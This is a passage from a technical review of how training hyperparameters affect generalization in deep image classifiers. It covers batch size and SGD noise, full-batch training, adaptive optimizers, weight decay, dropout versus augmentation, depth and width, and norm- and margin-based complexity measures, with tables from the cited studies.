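Shallue and colleagues have less evidence on final error than the number of models they trained suggests. For most combinations, they measured how many steps a network needed to reach a target error, which doesn't show how low the error could eventually go. They could train until the error had nearly stopped improving only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format), where the best results hardly differed between batch sizes. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with batches above 16,384 did not reach the target error of 25% within the budget until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. This fits the idea that small batches already regularize the network,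 which Shallue and colleagues accepted. They disputed only that large batches must lead to higher error.

Smith, Elsen and De (2020) replied in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* by training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps at every batch size, the comparison that should have favored large batches most. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Test accuracy was 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384, even though the network trained with the larger batches passed through the data about 3,200 times and the other about 400 times. In their experiments, large batches could do worse on the test set even when they reached a lower training loss.

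Their explanation is that the learning rate can't rise with the batch size indefinitely. Near a minimum, gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. While batches are small, raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size keeps the noise constant. Once the learning rate reaches the stability limit, any further increase in batch size reduces the noise. When the same Wide ResNet was trained for 200 epochs with tuned plain SGD, its test accuracy was flat up to a batch size of 512 and fell at larger sizes. Momentum made no difference up to 512 and helped beyond it.

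These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. The deficit that remains after tuning appears at batch sizes in the thousands, whereas the sweeps of Jiang and colleagues and of Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer stay between 32 and 300. In that range, tuning the learning rate would probably cancel most of the effect of batch size. The sweeps instead hold the learning rate fixed as the batch size changes, so the effect they attribute to batch size is largely due to an uncompensated change in noise. A good measure should still predict the resulting differences in generalization, but they are weak evidence about which batch size is best.

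### Training without sampling noise

If noise were indispensable, a network trained on the exact gradient of the whole training set could never match SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, set out to build a counterexample. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and changed the procedure until it caught up:

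| Training procedure | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, with a slow rise in learning rate at the start | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| + penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

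Clipping scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds 0.25. This limits the harm from the sudden jumps in loss that are common in full-batch training, although it does not remove them entirely. The penalty changes the quantity being minimized to

training loss + (η/4) × average over blocks of (length of the gradient on that block)²

Geiping and colleagues took the form of the penalty from earlier mathematical work, which showed that SGD with finite steps behaves approximately as if its loss contained this term. They added the term explicitly and left out the random sampling.

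Most of the initial 20-point difference arose because the full-batch network had taken only 300 steps and fitted the training data poorly, not because it generalized worse. After clipping, its training loss was similar to SGD's, but its error on new images was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. The penalty and the higher learning rate closed this remaining difference, which is the part that noise might explain. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%.

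With nearly the same settings, full-batch training was also more accurate than SGD on ResNet-50 (96.06% against 95.65%), ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, and came within about half a percentage point of SGD on VGG-16. These runs still involved some randomness from cropping and flipping the images, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20%.

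So random sampling is not necessary. This doesn't mean that it has no effect, because the penalty imitates small batches by keeping the gradient small on each block of images as well as on average. The penalty worked better with blocks of 32 than with blocks of 128. Adding it to ordinary SGD made no significant difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had the benefit.

In the same experiments, tuning determined whether SGD or the penalized full-batch network did better without any augmentation. The full-batch network reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its standard settings and 90.07% after Geiping and colleagues retuned SGD for this case.

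These batch size studies, from 2016 to 2021, used convolutional or fully connected image classifiers, so the batch sizes at which noise starts to matter may differ in newer architectures.

### Adaptive optimizers and the range of the search

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson et al., 2017) compared SGD with methods that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam and RMSProp. The adaptive methods generalized worse in the experiments, often even when they fitted the training data better. The paper also constructed a classification problem with two cleanly separable classes on which SGD makes no test errors and adaptive methods do little better than guessing. These results encouraged the belief that adaptive steps themselves harm generalization.

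There is a simple objection, which Shallue and colleagues had already made about momentum. Plain SGD is SGD with momentum at a coefficient of zero, so if the search over coefficients includes zero, momentum can't do worse. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, extended the argument to Adam. Its step is

change in weights = −α × *a* / (√*v* + ε)

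where α is the learning rate, *a* a running average of recent gradients and *v* a running average of their squares. The constant ε is there to prevent division by zero, and people usually leave it at a tiny value such as 10⁻⁸. If ε is instead much larger than √*v*, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam turns into SGD with momentum.

For instance, if Adam's ε and learning rate α are both 10, each step is very nearly −*a*, where *a* is the running average of the gradients. With the usual averaging coefficient of 0.9, *a* is a tenth of the running sum that SGD with momentum uses, so Adam takes almost the same steps as SGD with momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. A search that leaves ε at 10⁻⁸ and tries learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 excludes these settings.

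Choi and colleagues repeated one of the earlier comparisons, a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and found that the differences in test error disappeared once they tuned the optimizers' other settings along with the learning rate. Across their experiments, adaptive methods never did worse than momentum. The inclusion argument guarantees this only for an unlimited search, and someone who can run only ten trials may still do better with SGD because it has fewer settings to tune. But the result removes the main empirical support for the claim that adaptive methods necessarily generalize worse.

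In a sweep, "optimizer" means an optimizer together with the range of settings tried for it. Jiang and colleagues chose much lower learning rates for Adam, which is sensible given how people use it, but a different range could change the size of the gaps and perhaps their order.

### Weight decay as a control on the learning rate

*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Guodong Zhang, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that with ordinary optimizers such as SGD and Adam, weight decay helps networks with batch normalization mainly by raising the effective learning rate. The usual explanation, that penalizing large weights favors simpler functions, mostly doesn't apply to these networks. The other two mechanisms in the title concern optimizers that use estimates of curvature.

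Let **w** be the weights of a single normalized layer trained with plain SGD, and let |**w**| be their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling **w** doubles the layer's responses, but normalization divides out the factor, so the output depends only on the direction of **w**. The gradient is perpendicular to **w**, because moving along **w** doesn't change the output. It is also inversely proportional to |**w**|, because a change of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

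If the gradient has length *G* when |**w**| = 1, it has length *G*/|**w**| in general. A step of SGD then has length η*G*/|**w**| and turns the weights through an angle of about η*G*/|**w**|². The effective learning rate, η/|**w**|², therefore sets the speed of learning for this layer, rather than η alone.

Without weight decay, every step is perpendicular to the weights and so makes them longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, |**w**|² grows by η²*G*²/|**w**|² per step, and the effective learning rate falls even if η stays the same. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, which takes about 2ηλ|**w**|² off the squared length. The length settles where growth and shrinkage balance:

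2ηλ|**w**|² = η²*G*²/|**w**|²

which gives

effective learning rate = η/|**w**|² = √(2ηλ) / *G*

Once the length of the weights has settled at this balance, they turn through an angle of √(2ηλ) per step. For a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. The angle depends only on the product of the two, so quadrupling either one doubles it.

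Settling takes on the order of 1/(4ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 in this example. With the weaker decay of 0.00004 that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used, settling would take about 62,500 steps. In a run much shorter than the settling time, weight decay only slows the growth of the weights.

None of this restricts what the layer can compute, since it can express the same functions with short weights as with long ones. The usual account still applies to layers without normalization. These typically include the last layer, where shorter weights make the network less confident.

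Two attempts to remove the large-batch deficit with weight penalties are consistent with this explanation. When Smith and Le added a penalty to their small MNIST network, the difference between small and full batches shrank considerably. Shallue and colleagues increased the penalty on ResNet-50, which is normalized throughout, but needed label smoothing to control overfitting at large batch sizes. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove the explanation.

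The coupling also shows up in practice. In *A Disciplined Approach to Neural Network Hyper-Parameters*, Leslie Smith (2018) found that a network could train with learning rates of up to 3 when weight decay was 0.0001 or less, but not when it was 0.001. He attributed this to a need to balance different kinds of regularization. The formula suggests a more mechanical reason, since at a learning rate of 3 the stronger decay would rotate the weights by more than four degrees per step. In the full-batch runs of Geiping and colleagues, weight decay kept the effective learning rate from falling even as the nominal rate fell to a quarter of its peak.

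Francesco D'Angelo, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers trained for many epochs in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* They argue that weight decay changes the course of training, strengthening the implicit regularization from SGD noise, rather than limiting capacity. If they are right, raising weight decay in a normalized network is similar to raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch, so the effects of all three partly overlap in a sweep.

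It also means that the length of the weights may be a poor measure of complexity in such networks. At the balance point, |**w**|² equals *G*√(η/2λ), so for the same *G* a network trained with a higher learning rate has longer weights. If the higher learning rate also made it generalize better, a measure that predicts a larger gap for longer weights would wrongly rank it as generalizing worse.

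## Dropout, augmentation, depth and width, and how all eight compare

Dropout and augmentation both train a network on many randomly altered versions of each image while keeping its label. Dropout alters the signals inside the network, while augmentation alters the image.

### Why dropout adds little to augmentation

During training, dropout sets a random share *p* of a layer's outputs to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − *p*), so the next layer receives the same total on average. At test time, no outputs are dropped. Dropout is usually thought to improve generalization because no unit can depend on any one other unit, so the network has to spread the evidence for a label over many features.

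Augmentation relies on knowing which changes to an image preserve its label. A mirrored truck, for example, is still a truck. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) compares a "light" scheme, which flips images and shifts them by up to 10% of their size, with a "heavier" one that also rotates, stretches and shears them and changes their contrast and brightness. On a 32-pixel image, the light scheme allows shifts of up to three whole pixels each way, which gives 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 versions of every image. This turns CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 4.9 million, but they are far less useful than 4.9 million new photographs because the versions of each image are so similar.

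Hernández-García and König argue that dropout is a crude form of augmentation that makes random changes without using any knowledge of which ones make sense. If they are right, dropout should help a network trained on the original images but add little to one trained on images altered in well-chosen ways.

They tested this by retraining published networks with and without each technique, keeping the other hyperparameters at their original values. Their results isolate the effect of dropout for two architectures, a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million weights and a plain 12-layer convolutional network called All-CNN with 1.3 million weights. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from adding dropout to a network without weight decay.

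| Network and dataset | No augmentation | Light | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +1.91 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | +3.15 | +0.34 | +0.17 |
| Wide ResNet with little batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | +3.93 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Wide ResNet with little batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | +6.95 | −0.65 | −1.73 |
| All-CNN without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | +15.61 | +1.91 | +0.70 |
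| All-CNN without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | +21.93 | +5.01 | −3.06 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | −6.54 | −16.06 | −5.26 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | −5.60 | +0.45 | −0.69 |

In the first six rows, dropout helps without augmentation, but light augmentation removes most or all of the benefit. Changes of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the sampling error of a single test accuracy is 0.2 points or more.

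The last two rows don't fit the pattern, because dropout made the normalized All-CNN much worse even without augmentation. Adding weight decay alongside dropout brought its CIFAR-10 accuracy back up to 90.04% without augmentation and 93.26% with the light scheme. Hernández-García and König suspect that the regularizers needed retuning, because the original All-CNN had no batch normalization. These rows are better evidence that dropout's effect depends on the rest of the setup than evidence about its overlap with augmentation.

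Augmentation can largely replace dropout, but not the other way around. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, light augmentation added 5.15 points without dropout and still added 3.29 points with it.

Dropout and weight decay conflicted more with augmentation when there was less training data. When Hernández-García and König trained the Wide ResNet on 10% of CIFAR-10, dropout and weight decay together raised its accuracy from 60.39% to 70.73% without augmentation, but lowered it from 79.19% to 76.00% with light augmentation. The strength of both regularizers had been chosen for the full dataset, so a weaker setting might have done better.

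A much larger study of a different architecture supports the same conclusion. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, instead of sliding a small filter across it. They trained each model with all 28 combinations of seven augmentation strengths, two weight decay values and two regularization settings. The regularization setting was either none or dropout of 0.1 together with stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole layers at random. Dropout and stochastic depth always changed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of dropout.

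On ImageNet, almost every form of augmentation or regularization improved validation accuracy. On ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, both hurt all but the largest models when training lasted 30 passes through the data. With 300 passes, augmentation helped more of the models, but regularization still almost always hurt. Overfitting was probably not the main problem on so much data, so limiting the network only made the images harder to fit.

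Steiner and colleagues included random cropping and mirroring even in their "no augmentation" setting. They therefore compared some augmentation with more, and even the baseline may have left little for dropout to improve. The two studies, from 2018 and 2021, measure accuracy, which can stand in for the generalization gap only if the networks fit the training set equally well. The transformers trained on ImageNet-21k may not have fit it equally well.

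### Why larger networks can generalize better

The larger networks in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues tended to have smaller generalization gaps. Extra weights let a network express more functions, but they also change which function training finds, and this second effect can affect the gap more.

Park and colleagues found that wider networks tolerate more noise in SGD, which explains part of the effect of width. It can't explain all of it, because their plain convolutional networks with batch normalization did better when wider at almost every learning rate and batch size, not just at high noise.

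The same work suggests that the benefit of width may run out. Without batch normalization, and with the usual way of setting initial weights, the best ratio of learning rate to batch size stayed the same as networks grew wider, but the highest stable learning rate fell in inverse proportion to width. Suppose a network does best at its highest stable rate with batches of 128 images. At eight times the width, the highest stable rate is an eighth as large, so the batch has to shrink to 16 to keep the same ratio. At 128 times the width, the batch would hold one image, and any wider network would train with less noise than is best. Park and colleagues extrapolated this limit and did not train networks that wide.

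Explanations for depth are less quantitative. Carbonnelle gives a toy example with two classes of points in a plane, one of which forms two separate clusters. For each depth, he trained 50 networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Linear models did not distinguish the clusters, while the boundaries of three-layer networks tended to wrap around each one. If photographs of one class also form clusters, such boundaries should suit new images better. The example shows that depth favors these boundaries for points in a plane, but photographs are much more complex.

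Hernández-García and König tested All-CNN with three layers removed and with three layers added, and found that adding layers does not always help. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | 9 layers | 12 layers (original) | 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation or regularizers | 85.22% | 84.53% | 83.30% |
| Light augmentation | 90.02% | 93.26% | 93.46% |
| Light augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 82.02% | 93.26% | 85.04% |

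Without augmentation, accuracy fell slightly with each increase in depth. With light augmentation, the deepest network did best, though only by 0.2 points. The regularizers made no difference at the original depth but lowered accuracy by eight points at the other two, presumably because their strength had been tuned for the original network and suited only that one. The effect of depth in a sweep therefore depends on whether the other settings suit every depth equally well.

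Whether a larger model does better also depends on the amount of training data. When Steiner and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, their largest transformer, with 307 million weights, reached 75.72% accuracy, while one with 86 million weights reached 79.84%. When they trained the models on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet at higher resolution, the larger one reached 87.08% and the smaller one 86.15%. The larger model is both deeper and wider, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and width.

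A further qualification is double descent, in which test error can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again as a network grows. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) documented this for modern networks. The peak lies near the size at which the network can only just fit the training set, and it is most pronounced when some training labels are wrong. At that size there are few ways to fit every example, including any with wrong labels, so the network may have to learn an erratic function. A larger network has many ways to fit the same examples, and training tends to find a smoother one.

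Double descent affects how far the results of a sweep apply. Jiang and colleagues kept only networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly, so most of them probably lie beyond the peak in test error, where extra size helps. A sweep that included networks near the peak could find that extra size hurts. Augmentation makes the training set harder to fit, which moves the peak towards larger networks, so the same increase in width could help without augmentation and hurt with it.

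### How consistently each choice moves the gap

For each of their seven hyperparameters, Jiang and colleagues compared networks that differed only in that hyperparameter and used Kendall's tau to score the usual rule of thumb.

| Hyperparameter | Expected to give a smaller gap | Consistency (tau) | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Higher probability | 0.969 | 98% |
| Depth | More layers | 0.909 | 95% |
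| Weight decay | Stronger | 0.735 | 87% |
| Learning rate | Higher | 0.733 | 87% |
| Batch size | Smaller | 0.652 | 83% |
| Width | More channels | 0.171 | 59% |
| Optimizer | SGD, then Adam, then RMSProp | −0.055 | 47% |

The last column is calculated from tau. When there are no ties, tau equals 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the share of correctly ordered pairs.

These tau values measure how consistently a hyperparameter moves the gap in one direction, regardless of how much the gap changes. If more dropout always reduced the gap by a tenth of a point, its tau would be 1. A hyperparameter that changed the gap by ten points would have a tau of 0 if it raised the gap as often as it lowered it.

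The expected directions also hold only within limits. Jiang and colleagues expected generalization to improve with more dropout up to a probability of 0.5, and with higher learning rates and stronger weight decay up to the largest values in their grid. Far above those values, training would fail or the network would stop fitting the data.

### A rough guide to size

Jiang and colleagues made an artificial measure, the noisy oracle, by adding random noise to the true gap. Noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points will often reverse the order of two networks whose gaps differ by half a point, but rarely if they differ by eight points. The oracle therefore does well on a hyperparameter whose values produce widely different gaps, so its score gives a rough idea of how much each hyperparameter affects the gap.

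For two networks whose gaps differ by *d*, the oracle's expected tau is

expected tau = erf[*d* / (2 × noise)]

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 and flattens on the way. With noise of two points, a difference of one point gives 0.28, two points give 0.52 and four points give 0.84. Reading the formula backwards turns each published score into a difference in gap. Because the curve flattens, the true average difference must be at least that large.

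| Hyperparameter | Oracle score, noise of 2 points | Implied average difference (points) | Oracle score, noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.717 | At least 3.0 | 0.384 |
| Dropout | 0.657 | At least 2.7 | 0.375 |
| Learning rate | 0.536 | At least 2.1 | 0.305 |
| Weight decay | 0.388 | At least 1.4 | 0.184 |
| Batch size | 0.380 | At least 1.4 | 0.172 |
| Optimizer | 0.374 | At least 1.4 | 0.165 |
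| Width | 0.360 | At least 1.3 | 0.204 |

Depth, dropout and learning rate lead at both noise levels. Width moves from last place to fourth when the noise is larger, and the other four are too close to rank. The larger noise gives more weight to big differences, so width may have risen because it made a large difference in a few settings and little in most.

Even a hyperparameter with no effect would score above zero, because two networks with identical settings but different random starts also differ in their gaps. If random starts alone produced a standard deviation of half a point in the gaps, that score would be about 0.16. Part of the difference implied by the weaker hyperparameters' scores is therefore due to chance.

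The optimizer is the clearest example of why the size and consistency of an effect need separate figures. Its oracle score is almost the same as weight decay's, so changing either one altered the gap by a similar amount. But stronger weight decay reduced the gap in 87% of pairs, while the expected order of optimizers was right in only 47%. Which optimizer was best depended on the other settings, perhaps including how well each optimizer's range of learning rates suited the network.

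### Width and measurement noise

The weak result for width agrees with the sweep by Dziugaite and colleagues, in which only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons passed the noise filter. Five widths make 10 pairs at each of the 200 settings of everything else, or 2,000 pairs in all, so the total of 4,000 evidently includes each pair in both directions.

Dziugaite and colleagues attribute the result to their networks all having far more weights than they needed, so that adding more changed little. They also varied width only from 200 to 400 channels, whereas Jiang and colleagues varied it from 192 to 768.

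The count doesn't rule out an effect of width. The filter's threshold is about two points, several times the typical sampling error, so an average effect of one point would fall below it most of the time. The two sweeps are therefore consistent with each other, since width usually changes the gap by less than two points within these ranges.

### Where augmentation belongs

Neither sweep includes augmentation, but it probably has the largest effect of the eight. In Hernández-García and König's experiments, light augmentation without regularizers raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.2 points for the Wide ResNet and 8.7 for All-CNN. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 8.9 and 11.3 points. Heavier augmentation added less than one further point on CIFAR-10 for either network, so nearly all the benefit came from flips and shifts.

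These gains are not strictly comparable with the differences implied by the oracle. They come from other architectures and compare augmentation with no augmentation, while the oracle's figures for dropout cover the smaller steps from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.5 as well as the full step from 0 to 0.5. The full step probably changed the gap by more than 2.7 points.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer included augmentation in their sweep, using shifts of up to four pixels and flips. They don't report its average effect on generalization, but their scores suggest that the effect was very consistent. Each of their measures of intraclass clustering got a tau of 1.0 for augmentation in all three sets of networks, meaning it ordered all 48 pairs in each set correctly. That would be hard to explain if augmentation had reduced the generalization gap in some pairs and increased it in others. The simplest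 explanation is that augmentation improved generalization in every pair and changed the measures in a consistent direction too.

### How far the order depends on the ranges

Any such ranking depends on the range over which each hyperparameter varies. The grid of Jiang and colleagues covers a tenfold range of learning rates but only a fourfold range of batch sizes, and there is no natural way to compare the size of either range with a change in dropout from 0 to 0.5.

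The learning rate may rank above batch size almost entirely because its range is wider. A rough check is possible because both affect the noise in SGD mainly through their ratio. If the gap changes by about the same amount each time this ratio doubles, the learning rate's effect should be log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7, times that of batch size. The differences implied by the noisy oracle have a ratio of about 1.5 with noise of two points and 1.8 with noise of five. This agreement could be a coincidence, since batch normalization makes the ratio of learning rate to batch size a less exact guide to the noise in SGD.

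The design of the networks also partly explains the large effect of depth. Only one of the three convolutions in each block combines nearby positions, so after two blocks each output depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels. A two-block network can relate the front of a truck to its back only by averaging its class scores over these patches. After four blocks, the patch measures 31 by 31 pixels, almost the entire CIFAR-10 image.

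Adding blocks to this design therefore does more than add layers, and the same number of extra layers might matter much less in a network whose outputs already depended on the whole image. This may be one reason why, without augmentation, depth reduced the gap so reliably here while three extra layers made the All-CNN slightly worse.

Functional ANOVA, a form of analysis of variance, measures the size of each hyperparameter's effect more directly. It splits the variance in test accuracy across all combinations of settings into a share for each hyperparameter and a share for their interactions. Jiang and colleagues report rank statistics instead, but Hernández-García and König report enough results for a small example. On CIFAR-10, they combined three levels of augmentation with three choices of regularizer (none, dropout alone, and dropout with weight decay), giving nine versions of each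 normalized network.

| Share of the variance in test accuracy | Wide ResNet | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 94% | 24% |
| Regularizers | 3% | 61% |
| Interaction of the two | 3% | 15% |

For the Wide ResNet, augmentation accounts for nearly all the variance. For All-CNN, the regularizers matter most, mainly because dropout without weight decay did so badly there. Both columns use the same dataset and the same nine combinations, so changing only the architecture can reverse the order of importance, and a single badly chosen setting can be enough to cause this.

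## The view that small norms and wide margins predict generalization

Hyperparameters affect the trained weights. One long-standing idea is that the generalization gap tracks the size of those weights relative to how decisively the network classifies its training images. Capacity theory supports this idea with a bound on test error, which is easiest to derive for a classifier with a flat boundary.

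### Margins in a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score **w** · **x** from the weights **w** and the pixel values **x**, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. If the correct label *y* is 1 or −1, the output margin *y*(**w** · **x**) is positive when the answer is right. Dividing by the length of the weight vector gives the distance from the image to the boundary:

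distance = *y*(**w** · **x**) / |**w**|

Suppose every image has length at most *R*, and consider only classifiers that keep all *n* training images at least a distance *d* from the boundary. How large can *n* be if such classifiers can produce every possible labelling? For any one labelling, take the weights to have length 1. Each *y*ᵢ(**w** · **x**ᵢ) is then at least *d*, so the vector Σ*y*ᵢ**x**ᵢ has length at least *nd*. With labels chosen by coin tosses, however, the average squared length of that vector is only Σ|**x**ᵢ|², which is at most *nR*². Therefore

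*n*²*d*² ≤ *nR*², so *n* ≤ *R*²/*d*²

With *R* = 10 and *d* = 1, the limit is 100 images, regardless of the number of pixels and therefore weights. Most labellings of 50,000 images can't be fitted with every image at least *d* from the boundary, so when a classifier achieves this, its fit is good evidence that it has found a real pattern.

If γ is the smallest output margin, then *d* = γ/|**w**| and the limit becomes *R*²|**w**|²/γ². Only the ratio of norm to margin matters, since doubling all the weights doubles both.

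### The same argument for deep networks

In a multi-class network, the output margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Neyshabur and colleagues explain that the margin is essential here too because a network that already classifies every training image correctly can lower its cross-entropy further just by scaling up its scores. Longer training therefore produces larger weights, and norms without margins mostly reflect how long the optimizer ran. Because the smallest margin depends on a single image, researchers usually use a low percentile instead, such as the 5th or 10th.

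Deep networks also need a norm that takes account of several layers. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes, so a large margin relative to this product guarantees a certain distance from the boundary. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), turned this into a bound. Without constants and logarithmic factors, and with *m* training images of length at most *B*, it is roughly

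test error ≤ share of training images with margin below γ + *B* × *P* × *S* / (γ√*m*)

Here *P* is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and *S* is a sum over layers that compares the overall size of each layer's weights with its spectral norm. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that the bound would be invalid without *P*. Without it, multiplying the last layer by 10 would make γ ten times larger and the last term ten times smaller, although the network would make the same mistakes. Including *P* cancels this effect because *P* also becomes ten times larger.

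Early experiments supported this view. On CIFAR-10, margins divided by this spectral complexity were much closer to zero after training on random labels than on true ones. These scaled margins also stabilized during training while the weights kept growing. Neyshabur and colleagues found higher ratios of norm to margin with random labels than with true ones for all four norms they tried. They then trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network fitted the 10,000 perfectly, but the norms and the test error both rose with the number of random labels.

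Both experiments produced networks that generalized poorly by corrupting labels, a much cruder change than varying a hyperparameter. When Neyshabur and colleagues instead widened a small network trained on MNIST, the measures fell as the network grew to 128 hidden units. Beyond that size, some of them rose while test error kept falling.

### Four norms in a tiny network

Four quantities come up repeatedly in later tests:

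- parameter norm = √(sum of *w*² over all weights)
- distance from initialization = √(sum of (*w* − *w*₀)² over all weights), where *w*₀ is a weight's value before training
- product of spectral norms = ‖**W**₁‖ × ‖**W**₂‖ × … × ‖**W**ₖ‖ for *k* layers
- path norm = √(sum over all paths of (product of the weights on the path)²)

A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to one output.

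An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit receives 5 times the first input, and the second hidden unit receives 2 times the second input. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is 3 times the first hidden unit's value plus 4 times the second's.

The first layer stretches an input by at most 5, and the second by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the product of spectral norms is 25. The two paths have weights 5 × 3 = 15 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the path norm is √(225 + 64) = 17, which is also the most the network can stretch an input. The product is larger because it combines the worst case for each layer, and no single input is the worst case for both.

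Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. One can also do this for a single hidden unit by multiplying its incoming weight and dividing its outgoing weight by the same positive factor.

| | Original | Both hidden units rescaled | First hidden unit rescaled |
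|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 7.3 | 53.9 | 50.2 |
| Product of spectral norms | 25 | 25 | 200.6 |
| Path norm | 17 | 17 | 17 |

All three columns describe the same function, so two networks that behave identically can have different parameter norms. Rescaling alone does not change the path norm, though small changes to training can still reverse its trends.

Batch normalization creates a similar ambiguity, so Jiang and colleagues removed it by folding its scaling into the preceding convolution before they computed any measure. Folding divides a layer's weights by the spread of its responses, which cancels the raw length of the weights. The link between learning rate and weight length in normalized layers therefore doesn't carry over directly to the norms they computed.

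### Scores in the controlled sweep

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. A positive score means the measure tended to be higher where the gap was larger, as the theory predicts. The last column uses 1/γ², where γ is the 10th percentile of the output margins.

| | Parameter count | Spectral bound | Distance from initialization | Parameter norm | Path norm | Inverse margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
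| Batch size | 0 | −0.262 | −0.317 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.312 |
| Dropout | 0 | −0.762 | −0.833 | −0.516 | 0.270 | −0.593 |
| Learning rate | 0 | −0.665 | −0.718 | 0.174 | 0.049 | 0.234 |
| Depth | −0.909 | −0.908 | 0.526 | 0.330 | 0.934 | 0.758 |
| Optimizer | 0 | −0.131 | −0.214 | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.223 |
| Weight decay | 0 | −0.073 | −0.669 | 0.124 | 0.338 | −0.211 |
| Width | −0.171 | −0.240 | −0.166 | −0.170 | 0.178 | 0.125 |
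| **Tau** | −0.175 | −0.537 | −0.263 | 0.073 | 0.373 | 0.124 |
| **Psi** | −0.154 | −0.434 | −0.341 | 0.052 | 0.311 | 0.121 |

The spectral bound, which has the most theory behind it, did worst. Its predictions were wrong on average for every hyperparameter, and it ordered only about 23% of all pairs correctly. Results on SVHN were similar, with a tau of −0.616 and a Psi of −0.329.

Much of the trouble with depth comes from multiplying the layers' norms together. The two-block networks have seven convolutional layers and the eight-block networks have 25. If every layer had a spectral norm of 2, the product would be 128 for the two-block networks and about 34 million for the eight-block networks, even though the deeper networks usually have the smaller generalization gap.

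Jiang and colleagues also tried replacing the product of the layers' norms with the number of layers times the norms' geometric mean. For Frobenius norms (the root of a layer's summed squared weights), this raised tau from −0.297 to 0.418 and Psi from 0.117 to 0.378, both better than the path norm's scores. The scores for the other six hyperparameters stayed the same, so the entire improvement in Psi came from reversing the score for depth. Spectral norms still had a Psi of −0.223 after the same change.

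The path norm is the only measure in the table with a positive score for every hyperparameter, but its success also depends heavily on depth. Its scores for the other six hyperparameters average 0.21, which means it orders about 60% of pairs correctly. Its normalized mutual information with the generalization gap falls from 0.103 to 0.032 once depth is known.

### Why dropout raises the norms

Stronger dropout nearly always reduced the generalization gap, so the score of −0.833 for distance from initialization means that stronger dropout also almost always moved the weights further from where they started. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, because larger norms should mean more capacity and more overfitting.

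The stopping rule may explain this. Every network had to reach the same training cross-entropy, 0.1, and dropout makes each gradient noisier and the training images harder to fit. Networks with more dropout nearly always needed more steps to reach that loss, and more steps, each with extra noise, would carry the weights further. Higher learning rates also reduced the gap while moving the weights further, perhaps because each step was larger. In both cases, distance would partly reflect how the network was trained and would be a poor measure of how complicated its final function was.

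Weight decay is another possible explanation, because it pulls weights towards zero and so away from their initial values. Jiang and colleagues checked this by looking only at networks trained without it, and those that ended farther from their initial weights still tended to generalize better.

None of this contradicts the bounds, which don't determine how well a classifier with large norms generalizes. For the norms in this sweep, the bounds are far too loose to guarantee anything, so the theory gives little reason to expect a correct ranking.

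### Margins measured inside the network

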